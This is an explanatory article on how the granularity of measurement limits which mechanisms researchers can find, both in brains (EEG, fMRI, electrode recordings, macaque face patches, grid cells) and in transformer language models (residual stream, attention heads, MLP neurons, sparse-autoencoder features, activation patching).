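# How the granularity of access shapes which mechanisms interpretability can find

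## What can be recorded in a brain and in a language model, and how detail is lost

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by what its internal parts do. Most of it now concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Neuroscientists have done the same kind of work on brains for much longer. Researchers in both fields have to choose whether to measure the summed activity of a large region, the activity of single cells or units, or something in between. A method's granularity is the size of the smallest unit, in space or in time, that the method records or changes separately, and it limits which mechanisms the method can find.

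Here, a mechanism is a chain of causes that leads from an input to an output. The survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal concept of toxicity, or on something that merely tends to accompany toxic requests, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. A model that relies on the concept is much more likely to behave safely on new requests. One refusal is not enough to tell these mechanisms apart, so a researcher has to try many more inputs or measure something inside the model that differs between them.

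### Recording a brain

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Most of the signal comes from the summed inputs to large numbers of cortical neurons. EEG is fast enough to follow events of a few milliseconds, but its spatial resolution is very coarse because the skull and the tissue around it spread the currents, so each electrode records a weighted sum of many sources. *Spatial and temporal resolutions of EEG* puts the spatial resolution at around 5 to 9 cm, while *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, a short review, gives 1 to 2 cm. The difference is probably partly due to technique, since extra electrodes and mathematical corrections for the spreading both improve the resolution. Even on the finer estimate, the smallest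 patch that EEG can distinguish contains millions of neurons.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood rather than electrical activity. Blood oxygen is a slow and indirect sign of what the local neurons are doing, and fMRI gives one value at each time point for each voxel, the smallest volume that the scanner distinguishes. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) treats voxels 2 to 3 mm wide as conventional. *A modeling framework for determining modulation of neural-level tuning* estimates that a voxel-sized patch of the primary visual cortex holds 300,000 to 500,000 neurons. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* gives only about 40,000 for a larger voxel, so these counts are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. *Cross-species neuroscience* (Barron, Mars and colleagues, 2020) reports that voxels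 under a millimetre, which the most powerful scanners can manage, still contain tens of thousands of neurons.

fMRI has much lower temporal resolution than EEG. A scanner can take more than one image per second, but the blood response peaks about 5 seconds after the stimulus and is followed by an undershoot of about 30 seconds. Better scanners will not fix this. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) argues that the method's limits come from the brain's circuitry, not from physics or poor engineering. In some experiments the blood response stayed at full strength where spiking was entirely absent, because the response tracks an area's input and internal processing more closely than its output.

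Single-unit recording requires an electrode inside the brain. The electrode picks up the spikes of individual neurons right next to its tip, but spikes from farther away merge. Logothetis gives a radius of 100 to 300 micrometres for the mixed spiking of a small population, and 0.5 to 3 mm for the slower voltage changes of the local field potential, so researchers can study several granularities with one electrode by filtering its signal differently. The method's coverage is limited. For ethical reasons, researchers use it only in animals and in a few patients who have electrodes in the brain for medical reasons. Modern probes record thousands of neurons at once, which is still a minute share of a brain, and they favour neurons with large spikes. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, two pioneers of the method, compared it to cutting the back lawn with nail scissors, and Barron and colleagues think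 this complaint is still partly fair.

*The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020), an essay that dates from 2001, describes a "resolution problem" in recording the brain. EEG is fast enough to track behaviour but locates its sources poorly, while imaging locates them better but is orders of magnitude too slow. Even a machine that combined EEG's speed with imaging's spatial precision would be too coarse to follow the small cooperating groups of neurons that, in Buzsáki's view, carry the information.

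### Four levels of access to a transformer

Anyone who has a language model's weights can record every number in its computation, but the hard part is deciding which numbers to look at.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position by itself. Neither block replaces the vector that it receives. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the vector at a given position after layer i is

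r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the output of the attention block, m(i) is the output of the MLP, and r(0) is the vector of the token itself. This running total is the residual stream. To read it, a researcher needs only the activations (the values that the model computes on a given input) that pass from one layer to the next.

The attention block consists of many parallel heads. At each position, a head gives a weight to that position and to every earlier one, takes the weighted average of vectors computed from them, and contributes the result to a(i). a(i) is exactly the sum of the heads' contributions. The model sums them immediately, so a researcher has to record each head's contribution before that step.

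The MLP expands the vector into a larger number of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and then uses another matrix to compress the result back to the original size. The MLP neurons are these hidden units, measured after the nonlinearity and before the compression, so reading them requires access to the inside of the block. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly, for any single coordinate of any of these vectors. Arora and colleagues point out that the nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, which is some reason to expect the model's concepts to line up with hidden units. There is no similar reason to expect them to line up with the individual coordinates of m(i).

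Features are the fourth level. A feature is a direction in one of these vector spaces that stands for a single concept, and its strength is a weighted sum of many coordinates. These weights are not part of the model, so researchers have to train a dictionary of directions on the model's activations before they can read a feature.

Arora and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta. Its published configuration has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers, 32 heads per layer and 14,336 hidden units per MLP.

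| Level | Units in Llama 3.1 8B | What a researcher must have |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 32 vectors per token position | Activations between layers |
| Attention heads | 1,024 | Each head's output before the sum |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | Hidden activations inside each MLP |
| Features | 32,768 per layer in one published set of dictionaries | A trained dictionary and the activations it applies to |

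The last count differs from the others because whoever trains the dictionary chooses its size, in this case eight entries for every coordinate of the vector.

### Opposite signals cancel

Two neurons in one voxel can respond in opposite ways. One might fire 30 spikes per second when the animal sees a face and 10 when it sees a house, while the other does the reverse. The total is 40 in both cases, so a scanner that registers only the total detects no difference, even though each neuron distinguishes faces from houses very well.

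Real voxels contain neurons whose activity changes in opposite directions. In *Resting fMRI functional connectivity reflects fluctuations in inhibitory interneuron activity*, Zaldivar, Ives and colleagues (2026) implanted clusters of fine wires in five macaques, with the tips of each cluster inside about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and recorded spikes and fMRI simultaneously. Of 157 neurons, 46.5% fired more when the local fMRI signal rose and less when it fell, while 29.9% did the opposite. The animals sat quietly in the dark, so the result does not establish that the neurons have opposite preferences for stimuli.

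In the same recordings, the fMRI signal matched some types of neuron better than others, which suggests that a voxel is not a plain average of the neurons in it. All 32 neurons with narrow spikes, probably inhibitory cells that damp their neighbours' activity, followed the signal. The other 125, probably mostly excitatory, split nearly evenly between cells that followed it and cells that opposed it, so treating the scan as a summary of the whole population would be wrong for many of them.

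Cancellation is far worse in EEG and in MEG, which measures the magnetic fields of the same currents. *Detectability of cerebellar activity with magnetoencephalography and electroencephalography* simulated current sources at random places in the cortex and computed the share of their signal that survived. That share fell below half before ten sources were active, and it approached zero with more than 10,000. *Divergent Cortical Generators of MEG and EEG during Human Sleep Spindles* cites simulations on actual cortical anatomy in which over 90% of the signal cancelled when 1% of the sources were active together.

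Still, cancellation is seldom perfect, and much of brain imaging relies on the signal that remains. Neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to lines of particular orientations, and each voxel there contains cells for all of them. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* recounts how Yukiyasu Kamitani and Frank Tong found that voxels nevertheless respond slightly more to some orientations than to others. Suppose that a voxel's response averages 100.5 for one orientation and 99.5 for another, with random noise of about 5. One such voxel barely distinguishes the two, but combining 400 whose noise is independent makes the difference twenty times larger relative to the noise. Pattern decoding uses this principle, with researchers training a classifier to identify the stimulus from many weak signals. Alink and colleagues later found adjacent 2 mm voxels with reliably opposite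 preferences in a small patch of visual cortex.

Signals can cancel in a transformer as they do in a brain scan. If one head adds v = (3, −1) to the residual stream and another head in the same layer adds −v = (−3, 1), the stream is unchanged, and only the per-head outputs show that either head was active. Neurons that cancel in a scan still send their spikes separately to other neurons, so the brain still uses a distinction that the scanner lost. When heads cancel in the residual stream, however, the later layers also read only the sum. (If the second head is in a later layer, the layers in between do read v, and a record taken only afterwards misses it.) The sum doesn't show that the two heads are offsetting each other, or that an input that silences one would leave the other's contribution in the stream.

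### One reading, several causes

A reading can be ambiguous even when no signals cancel out. An area's fMRI signal may rise because its neurons fire more, or because excitation and inhibition have grown in proportion, with no net increase in the area's output. Logothetis warns that fMRI can confuse the two. Decoding has similar problems. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* describes how separate groups of similarly tuned neurons, each active in a different context, can look like a single representation that stays the same across contexts if they are clustered too finely for the scanner to tell apart.

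In language models the main source of such ambiguity is superposition, the storing of more features than a vector has dimensions, as directions that overlap. Mueller and colleagues trace the account to work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022. A vector of only two numbers is enough to see how it works. Let it carry three features whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

A = (0.5, 0.87), B = (0.5, −0.87), C = (−1, 0).

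Features A and B at full strength each set the first coordinate to 0.5, so a researcher who records only that coordinate cannot tell A from B. The texts that raise it will be of two unrelated kinds, with no obvious label for both. Such a unit is called polysemantic. Mueller and colleagues imagine one that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon mixed selectivity, and *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the issues that the two fields share.

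Recording both coordinates identifies the active feature as long as only one is active at a time. When A and B are active together, the vector is (1, 0). When all three are active, it is (0, 0), the same as when none are. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that each input activates few of them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits this sparsity to find the directions. It is a small network whose hidden layer is much wider than the vector it reads. Training pushes it to rebuild the vector accurately and to use few hidden units in doing so. Its first half, the encoder, computes

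f = g(W(x − b₁) + b₂),

where x is the vector, W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and g, in the traditional design, turns negative values into zero. The entries of f are the strengths of the features. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results.

In the example, let the rows of W be A, B and C, and let the offsets be zero. If the input is A, the three products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The function g turns them into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns A exactly. These three values each stand for one feature, unlike the ambiguous coordinate they replace. If A and B are active together, the products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The SAE then identifies the right features but at half their strength, so it reconstructs (0.5, 0) instead of (1, 0).

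Real dictionaries also contain errors, and they leave part of the activations unexplained by any feature. Arora and colleagues add that one concept may split into several features, and that a narrow feature may absorb some of the cases that belong to a broader one, so that the broader feature does not activate where its label suggests it should.

### Fast events blur

A neuron that fires 8 spikes in the first 50 milliseconds of a 200-millisecond window and then stops has an average rate of 40 spikes per second. A neuron that fires 2 spikes in each quarter of the window has the same average, so the average can't distinguish a brief burst from steady firing. Averaging over token positions in a language model loses the same kind of detail. A feature with strength 20 on one token in a hundred and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.2, the same as a feature with strength 0.2 on every token.

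fMRI signals are blurred in time even before they are averaged. If two areas become active 100 milliseconds apart, their blood responses peak at roughly 5.0 and 5.1 seconds, and a scanner that takes one image per second is unlikely to reveal from the peaks alone which area was active first. When stimuli are less than about 1.5 seconds apart, the responses to them also no longer simply add together, which makes them harder to separate.

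Blurred images can still preserve the order of events. The response to each event is spread over several seconds, so it affects several successive images, and slight differences between the patterns in those images can reveal the order. Barron and colleagues describe work that used this approach to decode sequences with steps of a few hundred milliseconds, and simulations suggesting that steps of about 100 milliseconds could in principle be decoded.

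### What a voxel discards and the residual stream keeps

A voxel's value is a single number that depends on hundreds of thousands of neurons. Many different firing patterns would produce the same number, and no analysis of the scan can establish which one occurred. Some differences in firing do change the voxel values, and decoding can detect only those.

The residual stream is coarse in another way, because it holds only the sum of the components' contributions. It is the model's full state at its position and layer. Mueller and colleagues call a full layer a causal bottleneck, because all the information in the model has to pass through it. If a researcher replaces a layer's output at every token position with the output from a run on a different input, the model answers exactly as if it had received that input. So any concept that the later layers extract from that state is present in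 it. But the sum does not show what each component contributed or how to separate one concept from another. For example, a coordinate of 7 may have come from contributions of 3 and 4, or of 10 and −3.

A researcher who has the model's weights can recover the missing detail by running the model again on the same input and recording the heads, the neurons, or both, whereas a neuroscientist cannot run a brain again from the same state. Researchers with the weights therefore work at a coarse level mostly to save compute and effort, and they can still find a mechanism they missed by going back with a finer method.

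Recordings at finer levels also miss things. A recording of every MLP neuron omits what the attention heads moved between positions, and a recording of every head's output omits the MLPs. Measuring a single neuron, however precisely, does not reveal a concept spread over a thousand neurons.

### From recording to cause

At any level, a record shows only which internal values accompany which inputs and outputs. Researchers usually read such a record with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a concept. A probe may detect a concept that is present in the activations but that the model does not use. Mueller and colleagues count such false positives among the method's main drawbacks.

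To find out what the model does use, one has to change something. Causal mediation analysis treats an internal unit as a mediator, a step through which the input X affects the output. The experimenter picks a metric m, usually computed from the output, and compares a normal run with a run in which the mediator V has a different value. The difference is the indirect effect of V:

IE = m(V = v | X = x) − m(do(V = v′) | X = x).

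Here v is the value V takes on input x without intervention, v′ is the value that replaces it, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value instead of waiting for an input that would produce it.

Ablation switches off a unit by replacing its activation with zero or with its average over many inputs. Zero is simpler, but the unit may never take that value in normal use, so the model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to the question. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a run on another input. Suppose a model reads "The parents" and has to choose between "are" and "is", and let m be its score for "are" minus its score for "is". If m is normally 4 but is −4 on the input "The parent", changing the input has a total effect of 8. If m falls to 1 when the model reads "The parents" but one attention head is given the output it had on "The parent", that head's indirect effect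 is 3, a substantial part of the total.

Researchers use the same interventions to test circuits. A circuit is the subset of a model's units and connections that they think produces one behaviour. To measure its faithfulness, they ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour remains. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 for the circuit alone, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. To test completeness, they ablate the circuit and keep the rest. If the circuit contains everything relevant to the behaviour, m should then drop to 0.

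The choice of unit affects these experiments as much as it affects a recording. If two heads write v and −v and nothing else, ablating both changes nothing, but ablating one leaves the other's contribution uncancelled. Ablating a single head can also hide its role, because other heads sometimes compensate and make a head that contributes in normal runs appear dispensable.

An exhaustive search also takes a lot of compute, because it runs the model once per unit for every input. In Llama 3.1 8B, that means 32 runs for the layers, 1,024 for the heads and 458,752 for the MLP neurons. Testing every group of units this way is infeasible, since the 32 heads of a single layer alone form more than four billion combinations. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate every unit's effect from a few passes through the model, but this linear approximation is sometimes wrong.

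Mueller and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a trade-off between granularity and number. Layers are few and easy to search, but finding that a concept is somewhere in layer 14 does not show how the model encodes or uses it. Heads and neurons are natural parts of the model that a researcher can go through one by one, but most of them are polysemantic. Directions are the easiest to interpret, but there are infinitely many of them, so finding the useful ones requires some form of training. The results of that training vary with the set-up and with chance, and may include concepts that were never in the model. Which of these drawbacks is acceptable depends on the purpose. A whole layer may be precise enough for editing a stored fact, but the survey recommends starting from directions when explaining a behaviour.

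Arora and colleagues found circuits of MLP neurons about as small as those made of SAE features, so the survey's negative assessment of neurons as a means of explanation is open to dispute. Linear tools of any kind may also miss some concepts. Mueller and colleagues cite evidence that networks can encode a feature in a vector's length, regardless of its direction, and a dictionary of directions cannot represent such a feature.

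## Face identity and grid cells: what a brain scanner averages away

Researchers can seldom check what a brain scan has missed, because few laboratories have both scans and electrode recordings of the same brain area responding to the same stimuli. The face patches of the macaque monkey are an exception. These small areas of the temporal lobe, on the side of the brain, respond more to faces than to other objects. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, applied pattern decoding to both kinds of data from these patches. They could tell from the scans which way a face was turned but not whose face it was, even though the neurons distinguished individual faces very well.

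### One set of faces, two kinds of recording

The published experiment used pictures of five men, each from five viewpoints. Neuroskeptic points out in *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* that only one of the five scanned monkeys also had electrode recordings. *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI* (Dubois, 2013) gives more detail on an earlier round of the work, with pictures of four men and scans of two monkeys.

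The electrode data in that round came from experiments on three monkeys between 2004 and 2008. The monkeys looked at 200 pictures of 25 people, each shown from eight directions, for 200 milliseconds per picture. Dubois used 68 neurons from the middle face patches (ML and MF), 105 from the anterior lateral patch (AL) and 159 from the anterior medial patch (AM), which lies farthest forward. The electrodes picked up only two or three neurons at a time, so Dubois treated neurons from different days and animals as one population.

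Two other monkeys in a scanner viewed 20 of these pictures, which showed four men in five views each, from full left to full right profile. Each picture stayed on screen for 24 seconds, long enough for the slow blood response to build up. Conditions were unusually good for fMRI, with voxels only 1 mm wide and an iron-based contrast agent that roughly tripled the signal-to-noise ratio. Dubois trained the same kind of linear classifier on the firing rates and on the voxel values. Chance accuracy was one in five for viewpoint and one in four for identity.

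For viewpoint, the classifier beat chance with both kinds of data in every patch. Even its mistakes matched. With neurons from AL it often mixed up left and right profiles, and it did the same with voxels from AL. The rank correlation between the two tables of right and wrong answers was about 0.78 in both monkeys. (In AM it was 0.58 in one monkey and 0.35 in the other, and the lower figure could be chance.)

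For identity, however, the neurons in AM separated the four men almost perfectly, while the voxels in AM did no better than chance. Dubois tried larger and smaller patches and several ways of selecting voxels, but none worked. In one monkey, the classifier recognised one man well from the voxels of AL and the middle patches, but his pictures were markedly brighter than the others, and Dubois attributes the result to that.

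| Patch | Voxels in the two scanned monkeys | Viewpoint tuning shared within 1 mm | Identity tuning shared within 1 mm | Read reliably from fMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF | 346 and 798 | Strongly | No more than chance | Viewpoint |
| AL | 235 and 312 | Strongly | No more than chance | Viewpoint |
| AM | 95 and 116 | Weakly | Weakly | Viewpoint |

### Why viewpoint survives the averaging

Dubois checked several mundane explanations. Scans of the front of the temporal lobe tend to be noisy, but AM in one monkey had about the same signal-to-noise ratio as patches in the other monkey from which the classifier did read viewpoint. Another possibility was that too few neurons respond to any one face to increase blood flow. In AL, however, the neurons' code for identity was slightly less sparse than their code for viewpoint. A lack of data doesn't explain the failure to read identity either,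 since each man appeared in five pictures and each viewpoint in only four. AL is the most informative case, because the classifier could read viewpoint but not identity from the same voxels in the same scans.

The difference was in how the neurons were arranged in the tissue. In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to respond best to the same viewpoints, but their responses to the different men were no more alike than expected by chance.

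A scanner can tell two faces apart more easily when neurons with the same preference are clustered. Suppose that each neuron in a voxel fires 30 spikes per second for one of two men and 10 for the other, and that the scanner registers the total. If neighbours' preferences are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the totals for the two men typically differ by 1/√N of the average total, where N is the number of neurons. Dubois puts the density of the cortex at 20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. With 25,000 neurons in a 1 mm voxel, the difference is about 0.6%. If the same neurons form 10 clumps of 2,500, with one preference per clump, there are only 10 independent preferences, and the difference rises to 1/√10, or about 32%.

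Decoding can add up small differences across many voxels, so scattered tuning makes a variable hard to read but not impossible in principle. Dubois calls identity very difficult to pick up, rather than impossible.

The clustering account fits AL better than AM. In AM, both kinds of tuning were only weakly clustered, yet fMRI still recovered viewpoint and not identity, so something else probably contributes. The evidence is also correlational, because researchers can't change how a monkey's neurons are arranged and scan it again. Most of the neurons came from animals that weren't scanned. As a partial check, Dubois analysed 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys and found that they also carried both viewpoint and identity.

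Researchers can look for mixed populations without relying on clustering, because neurons often respond less to a repeated stimulus, an effect called repetition suppression or adaptation. Dubois imagines a voxel in which half the neurons respond to Brad Pitt and half to Tom Cruise, so the scanner shows the same response to either actor. After many pictures of Pitt, the voxel's response should fall, and a picture of Cruise should restore it because the Cruise neurons have not adapted. When the team tried this on the two monkeys, it found no consistent effect for identity or viewpoint. Since the neurons certainly carried information about viewpoint, Dubois concludes that the experiment was probably too weak to detect either effect.

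### Where scanning succeeds

Some researchers have decoded face identity from human fMRI. In *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, Axelrod and Yovel (2015) showed Israeli volunteers eight pictures each of Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres, and analysed scans from 17 of the volunteers. A classifier using activity in the fusiform face area, a region on the underside of the brain, told the two politicians apart more often than chance. The researchers subtracted the average response to each man before training the classifier, so it could not succeed just because one face produced a stronger overall response. Pictures of the same man were also no more alike, pixel by pixel, than pictures of different men.

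These results conflict less than they seem to. Axelrod and Yovel tested other face areas, including one at the front of the temporal lobe that may be the human counterpart of AM, and found no information about identity in any of them. Their task was also easier in one respect, because the politicians faced almost straight ahead in every picture, whereas Dubois's classifier had to group a man's two profiles with his frontal view. Two faces can differ in some property of shape for which the neurons are clustered, and that would be enough for fMRI to tell two particular men apart. Earlier human studies disagree about both areas. The fair conclusion is that fMRI can sometimes distinguish particular faces, but its failure to do so is poor evidence that the neurons don't distinguish them.

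Scanning also found the face patches, which is a stronger point in its favour. Before then, electrode studies had reported face-selective cells in scattered clusters, making up at most 20 to 30% of the cells in any region of the temporal lobe. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, scanned two macaques, picked the largest face patch, an area of about 16 square millimetres, and put electrodes into it. Of the neurons that responded to pictures, 97% were face-selective, meaning that their responses to faces and to other objects differed by at least a factor of two. Without the cells that faces suppressed, the figure is 90%.

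The localising scan correctly showed the neurons' preference for faces, but distinguishing individual faces required electrodes. From the firing of 94 of the same neurons, Tsao and colleagues could pick out the exact face among 96 pictures 74% of the time, compared with about 1% by guessing. The preference for faces over objects extends across whole patches several millimetres wide. Nearby neurons share viewpoint tuning over about a millimetre in some of the patches, and hardly share identity tuning at all. The three properties also become harder to detect with a scanner in that order.

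Electrode recordings later confirmed the pattern in people. *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal the Selectivity of a Human Face Area* (2021) reports that most visually responsive neurons inside a face area found with fMRI strongly preferred faces. But *The effect of face inversion for neurons* (2015) reports that face-preferring cells also lie scattered outside the patches, and a researcher who records only where the scan shows a patch will miss them.

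A strong response in the scanner also doesn't always mean that individual neurons respond the same way. Recordings from epilepsy patients had shown that neurons in the right amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, respond more to animals than to other pictures. When Dubois scanned healthy volunteers, the response to animals was borderline, and the amygdala on both sides responded overwhelmingly to faces, which the patients' neurons had not favoured. The scanner may have registered incoming signals that did not make the amygdala's cells fire. But slow voltage changes recorded in the patients, which should reflect such input, did not favour faces either, and the mismatch remains unexplained.

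### The neurons inside one voxel

Comparisons between animals leave room for doubt, so the best evidence comes from recording neurons during the scan. Zaldivar and colleagues did this in two face patches, one of them AM, and found neurons whose activity moved opposite to the local fMRI signal. Each recording site was about the size of one of Dubois's voxels.

Zaldivar, Koyano and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide functional connectivity of face patch neurons during rest*, mapped how each neuron's firing correlated with fMRI signals in the rest of the brain. Neighbouring neurons had maps of much the same shape but often with the signs reversed, so that where one neuron's map was positive, its neighbour's was negative. Many neurons were also linked to the lateral geniculate nucleus (a relay between the eye and the cortex) and to brainstem centres that regulate arousal, with the opposite sign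 to their links in the cortex. This pattern was absent when the researchers drew the map from the local fMRI signal instead.

The 2026 analysis compared the maps of narrow-spiking and broad-spiking neurons with the fMRI map. The closest match, with a similarity of 0.88 (1 is a perfect match), came from a group of 12 narrow-spiking neurons, which were probably inhibitory. The broad-spiking neurons split into two groups, with similarities of 0.80 and −0.81. Researchers commonly take correlated fMRI signals in distant areas as a sign that the areas communicate through long-range excitatory fibres. Zaldivar and colleagues accept that this may well be so, but the fMRI signal follows the local inhibitory cells most closely. Twelve neurons is a small sample, and spike shape is only a rough guide to cell type.

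The animals were resting, so these results don't directly show that face-identity signals cancel in AM. At rest, neighbouring neurons differ mainly in sign. The 2022 study cites earlier work in which neighbouring neurons had markedly different maps while monkeys watched films.

A mix of neurons can also produce a combined signal that matches none of them. Neuroscientists who study reward want to separate value (how good an outcome is) from motivation or salience (how much is at stake, whether good or bad). Bissonette, Gentry and colleagues (2014) explain the usual test in *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*. A value signal should be highest for a promised reward, lower for a neutral outcome and lowest for a threatened punishment, while a motivation signal should be high for both the reward and the threat. Researchers typically assume that this test works for voxels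 as well as neurons.

In the ventral striatum of rats, a region deep in the brain, Bissonette and colleagues found both value neurons and motivation neurons. The rats smelled an odour that signalled a large reward, a small reward, or a small reward with a dose of bitter quinine for any mistake. Suppose a value neuron fires 12, 8 and 4 spikes in these three cases and a motivation neuron fires 12, 8 and 12. Their total is 24, 16 and 16. In a scan of the pair, the region would seem to respond to large rewards but not to the threat, although the threat changes the firing of both neurons. A coarse measure would probably have given the right answer in two regions of the monkey brain, because the average over 176 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex followed value and the average over 135 neurons in the premotor cortex followed motivation. But a researcher who has only the scan can't tell whether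 the average is misleading.

### A coarse signature of grid cells

Grid cells, which Torkel Hafting and colleagues described in rats in 2005, seem very hard to detect with a brain scanner. These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, near the hippocampus, and each one fires whenever the animal crosses one of a set of points arranged across the floor in a regular triangular pattern. Each cell's pattern has a spacing between points, an orientation, and an offset, which is how far the whole pattern is shifted. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* explains that neighbouring cells share spacing and orientation, but that together their firing points are spread evenly over the floor.

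A simple model of a cell's firing rate at position x is

f(x) = c + a[cos(k₁·(x − p)) + cos(k₂·(x − p)) + cos(k₃·(x − p))],

where c is the average rate, a sets the height of the peaks and p is the offset. The vectors k₁, k₂ and k₃ point in directions 60 degrees apart. Their length fixes the spacing and their directions fix the orientation, so they are the same for all the cells in the neighbourhood.

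If three cells have offsets a third of a wavelength apart along the first wave, their cosines for that wave sum to zero at every position. Where the first cell's cosine is 1, for example, the other two are −0.5 each, and a quarter of a wavelength farther on, the three values are 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The same is true of the other two waves, so the total for N cells with evenly spread offsets is Nc, wherever the animal is and whichever way it runs. A voxel full of such cells has a constant signal, which does not show the grid pattern. Random offsets leave a remainder, but it grows only as √N.

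Now suppose that a cell's firing also depends on the direction of movement θ relative to the grid. The grid has three axes, and an animal can run along each of them in two directions, so there are six aligned directions, 60 degrees apart. The simplest dependence with this symmetry multiplies each cell's rate by 1 + b cos 6(θ − α), where α is the orientation of the grid and b is the strength of the effect. The offset p does not appear in this factor, and α is the same for every cell, so the factor comes out of the sum:

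total = Nc[1 + b cos 6(θ − α)].

The total rises and falls six times as θ goes once around the circle. If the cells had random orientations, this term would cancel, as the offsets did. The signal therefore survives only if the cells share an orientation. Something must also make their firing depend on direction, since the grid pattern alone does not.

In 2010 Christian Doeller, Caswell Barry and Neil Burgess predicted such a signal from the rodent findings and found it in people moving through a virtual landscape. The fMRI signal in the entorhinal cortex varied with running direction in a six-fold pattern that depended on running speed. According to *Repetition suppression*, a review of the adaptation method, the signal also appeared in parts of the prefrontal, parietal and temporal cortex.

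The analysis has to allow for the fact that α is unknown. Because

cos 6(θ − α) = cos 6α · cos 6θ + sin 6α · sin 6θ,

one can fit the two terms cos 6θ and sin 6θ to part of the data, work out α from their sizes, and then test whether the signal peaks at the predicted directions in the rest. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making*, for instance, estimated the orientation from three of four scanning runs and tested it on the fourth.

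Researchers probably would not have found this coarse signal without already knowing the fine mechanism from rat recordings. They chose both the sixfold symmetry and the brain region to examine before the first scan. *Grid-cell representations in mental simulation* tested for the pattern in people who imagined facing different directions, and predicted it in the likely human counterpart of the area where rodents have most of their grid cells. A search through every symmetry in every region would have given little reason to settle on this one.

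A coarse method doesn't always need advance knowledge of what to look for. Researchers found the face patches with scans and recorded from their neurons afterwards. Any experimenter might compare responses to faces and objects, and the comparison produces a large signal. Scans alone could probably also have revealed the confusion between mirror-image profiles in AL, since researchers can tabulate a classifier's errors without assuming anything about mirror symmetry. Advance knowledge seems to be necessary when the signal that survives averaging is small and has a form that nobody would otherwise test for.

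### Where the six-fold signal comes from

Researchers now use the signal as a proxy for grid-cell activity in people, whose neurons they can rarely record. Horner, Bisby and colleagues (2016), in *Grid-like Processing of Imagined Navigation*, found it both when volunteers moved through a virtual environment and when they imagined the same paths. *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* applied the test to the direction of eye movements. But it is not clear that grid cells cause the signal, and it supports conclusions about them only if they do.

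Bin Khalid, Reifenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*, simulated 1,024 grid cells to compare three explanations of the six-fold signal. In the first, some grid cells are also tuned to the direction of the head, and their preferred directions line up with the axes of the grid. This produced a six-fold signal regardless of how the simulated person moved. But it requires narrow tuning and close alignment, and there is little evidence for either. One study of rats found ten-fold symmetry in the preferred directions, which would produce no six-fold signal.

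The second explanation is repetition suppression. A person who moves along an axis of the grid keeps crossing firing points of the same few cells at short intervals, so those cells respond more weakly. In other directions, more cells fire, each less often. The signal is therefore lowest along the axes and highest halfway between them, so a researcher who took the peaks for the axes would be wrong by 30 degrees. The effect needs long straight paths, and it vanished when the simulated person wandered as rats do. Nobody has measured how quickly grid cells' responses weaken with repetition, so the real size of the effect is unknown.

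The third explanation again relies on clustering. If neighbouring grid cells had similar offsets, the offsets in a voxel would not cancel completely. Rodent recordings show some similarity, but only over very short distances. Bin Khalid and colleagues estimate that a 3 mm voxel contains about 8,000 grid cells, and in their simulations the offsets of that many cells were almost evenly spread. Even with unrealistically strong clustering, a genuine signal appeared only when every path began at the same point. Like face identity in AL, grid-cell offset varies so much between neighbouring cells that averaging over a voxel removes it.

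With realistic settings, the first two explanations gave a signal about ten times larger than the remainder left by random offsets. Even so, the cells' total firing varied by only 1 or 2%, and it is uncertain how firing in the entorhinal cortex translates into an fMRI signal. Some studies have found no six-fold signal. *Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space*, an EEG study of vowels, found none, though EEG may be too coarse to detect it.

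Bin Khalid and colleagues propose to settle this by having the same people move in three ways: along winding paths, along long straight stretches joined by turns, and outward from a single point. A signal in all three conditions would favour head-direction tuning, while one that disappeared on the winding paths would favour repetition suppression. When they ran their models on paths people had taken in earlier experiments, only head-direction tuning produced a significant signal. Head-direction cells that are not grid cells would produce the same signal if something else spaced their preferred directions 60 degrees apart.

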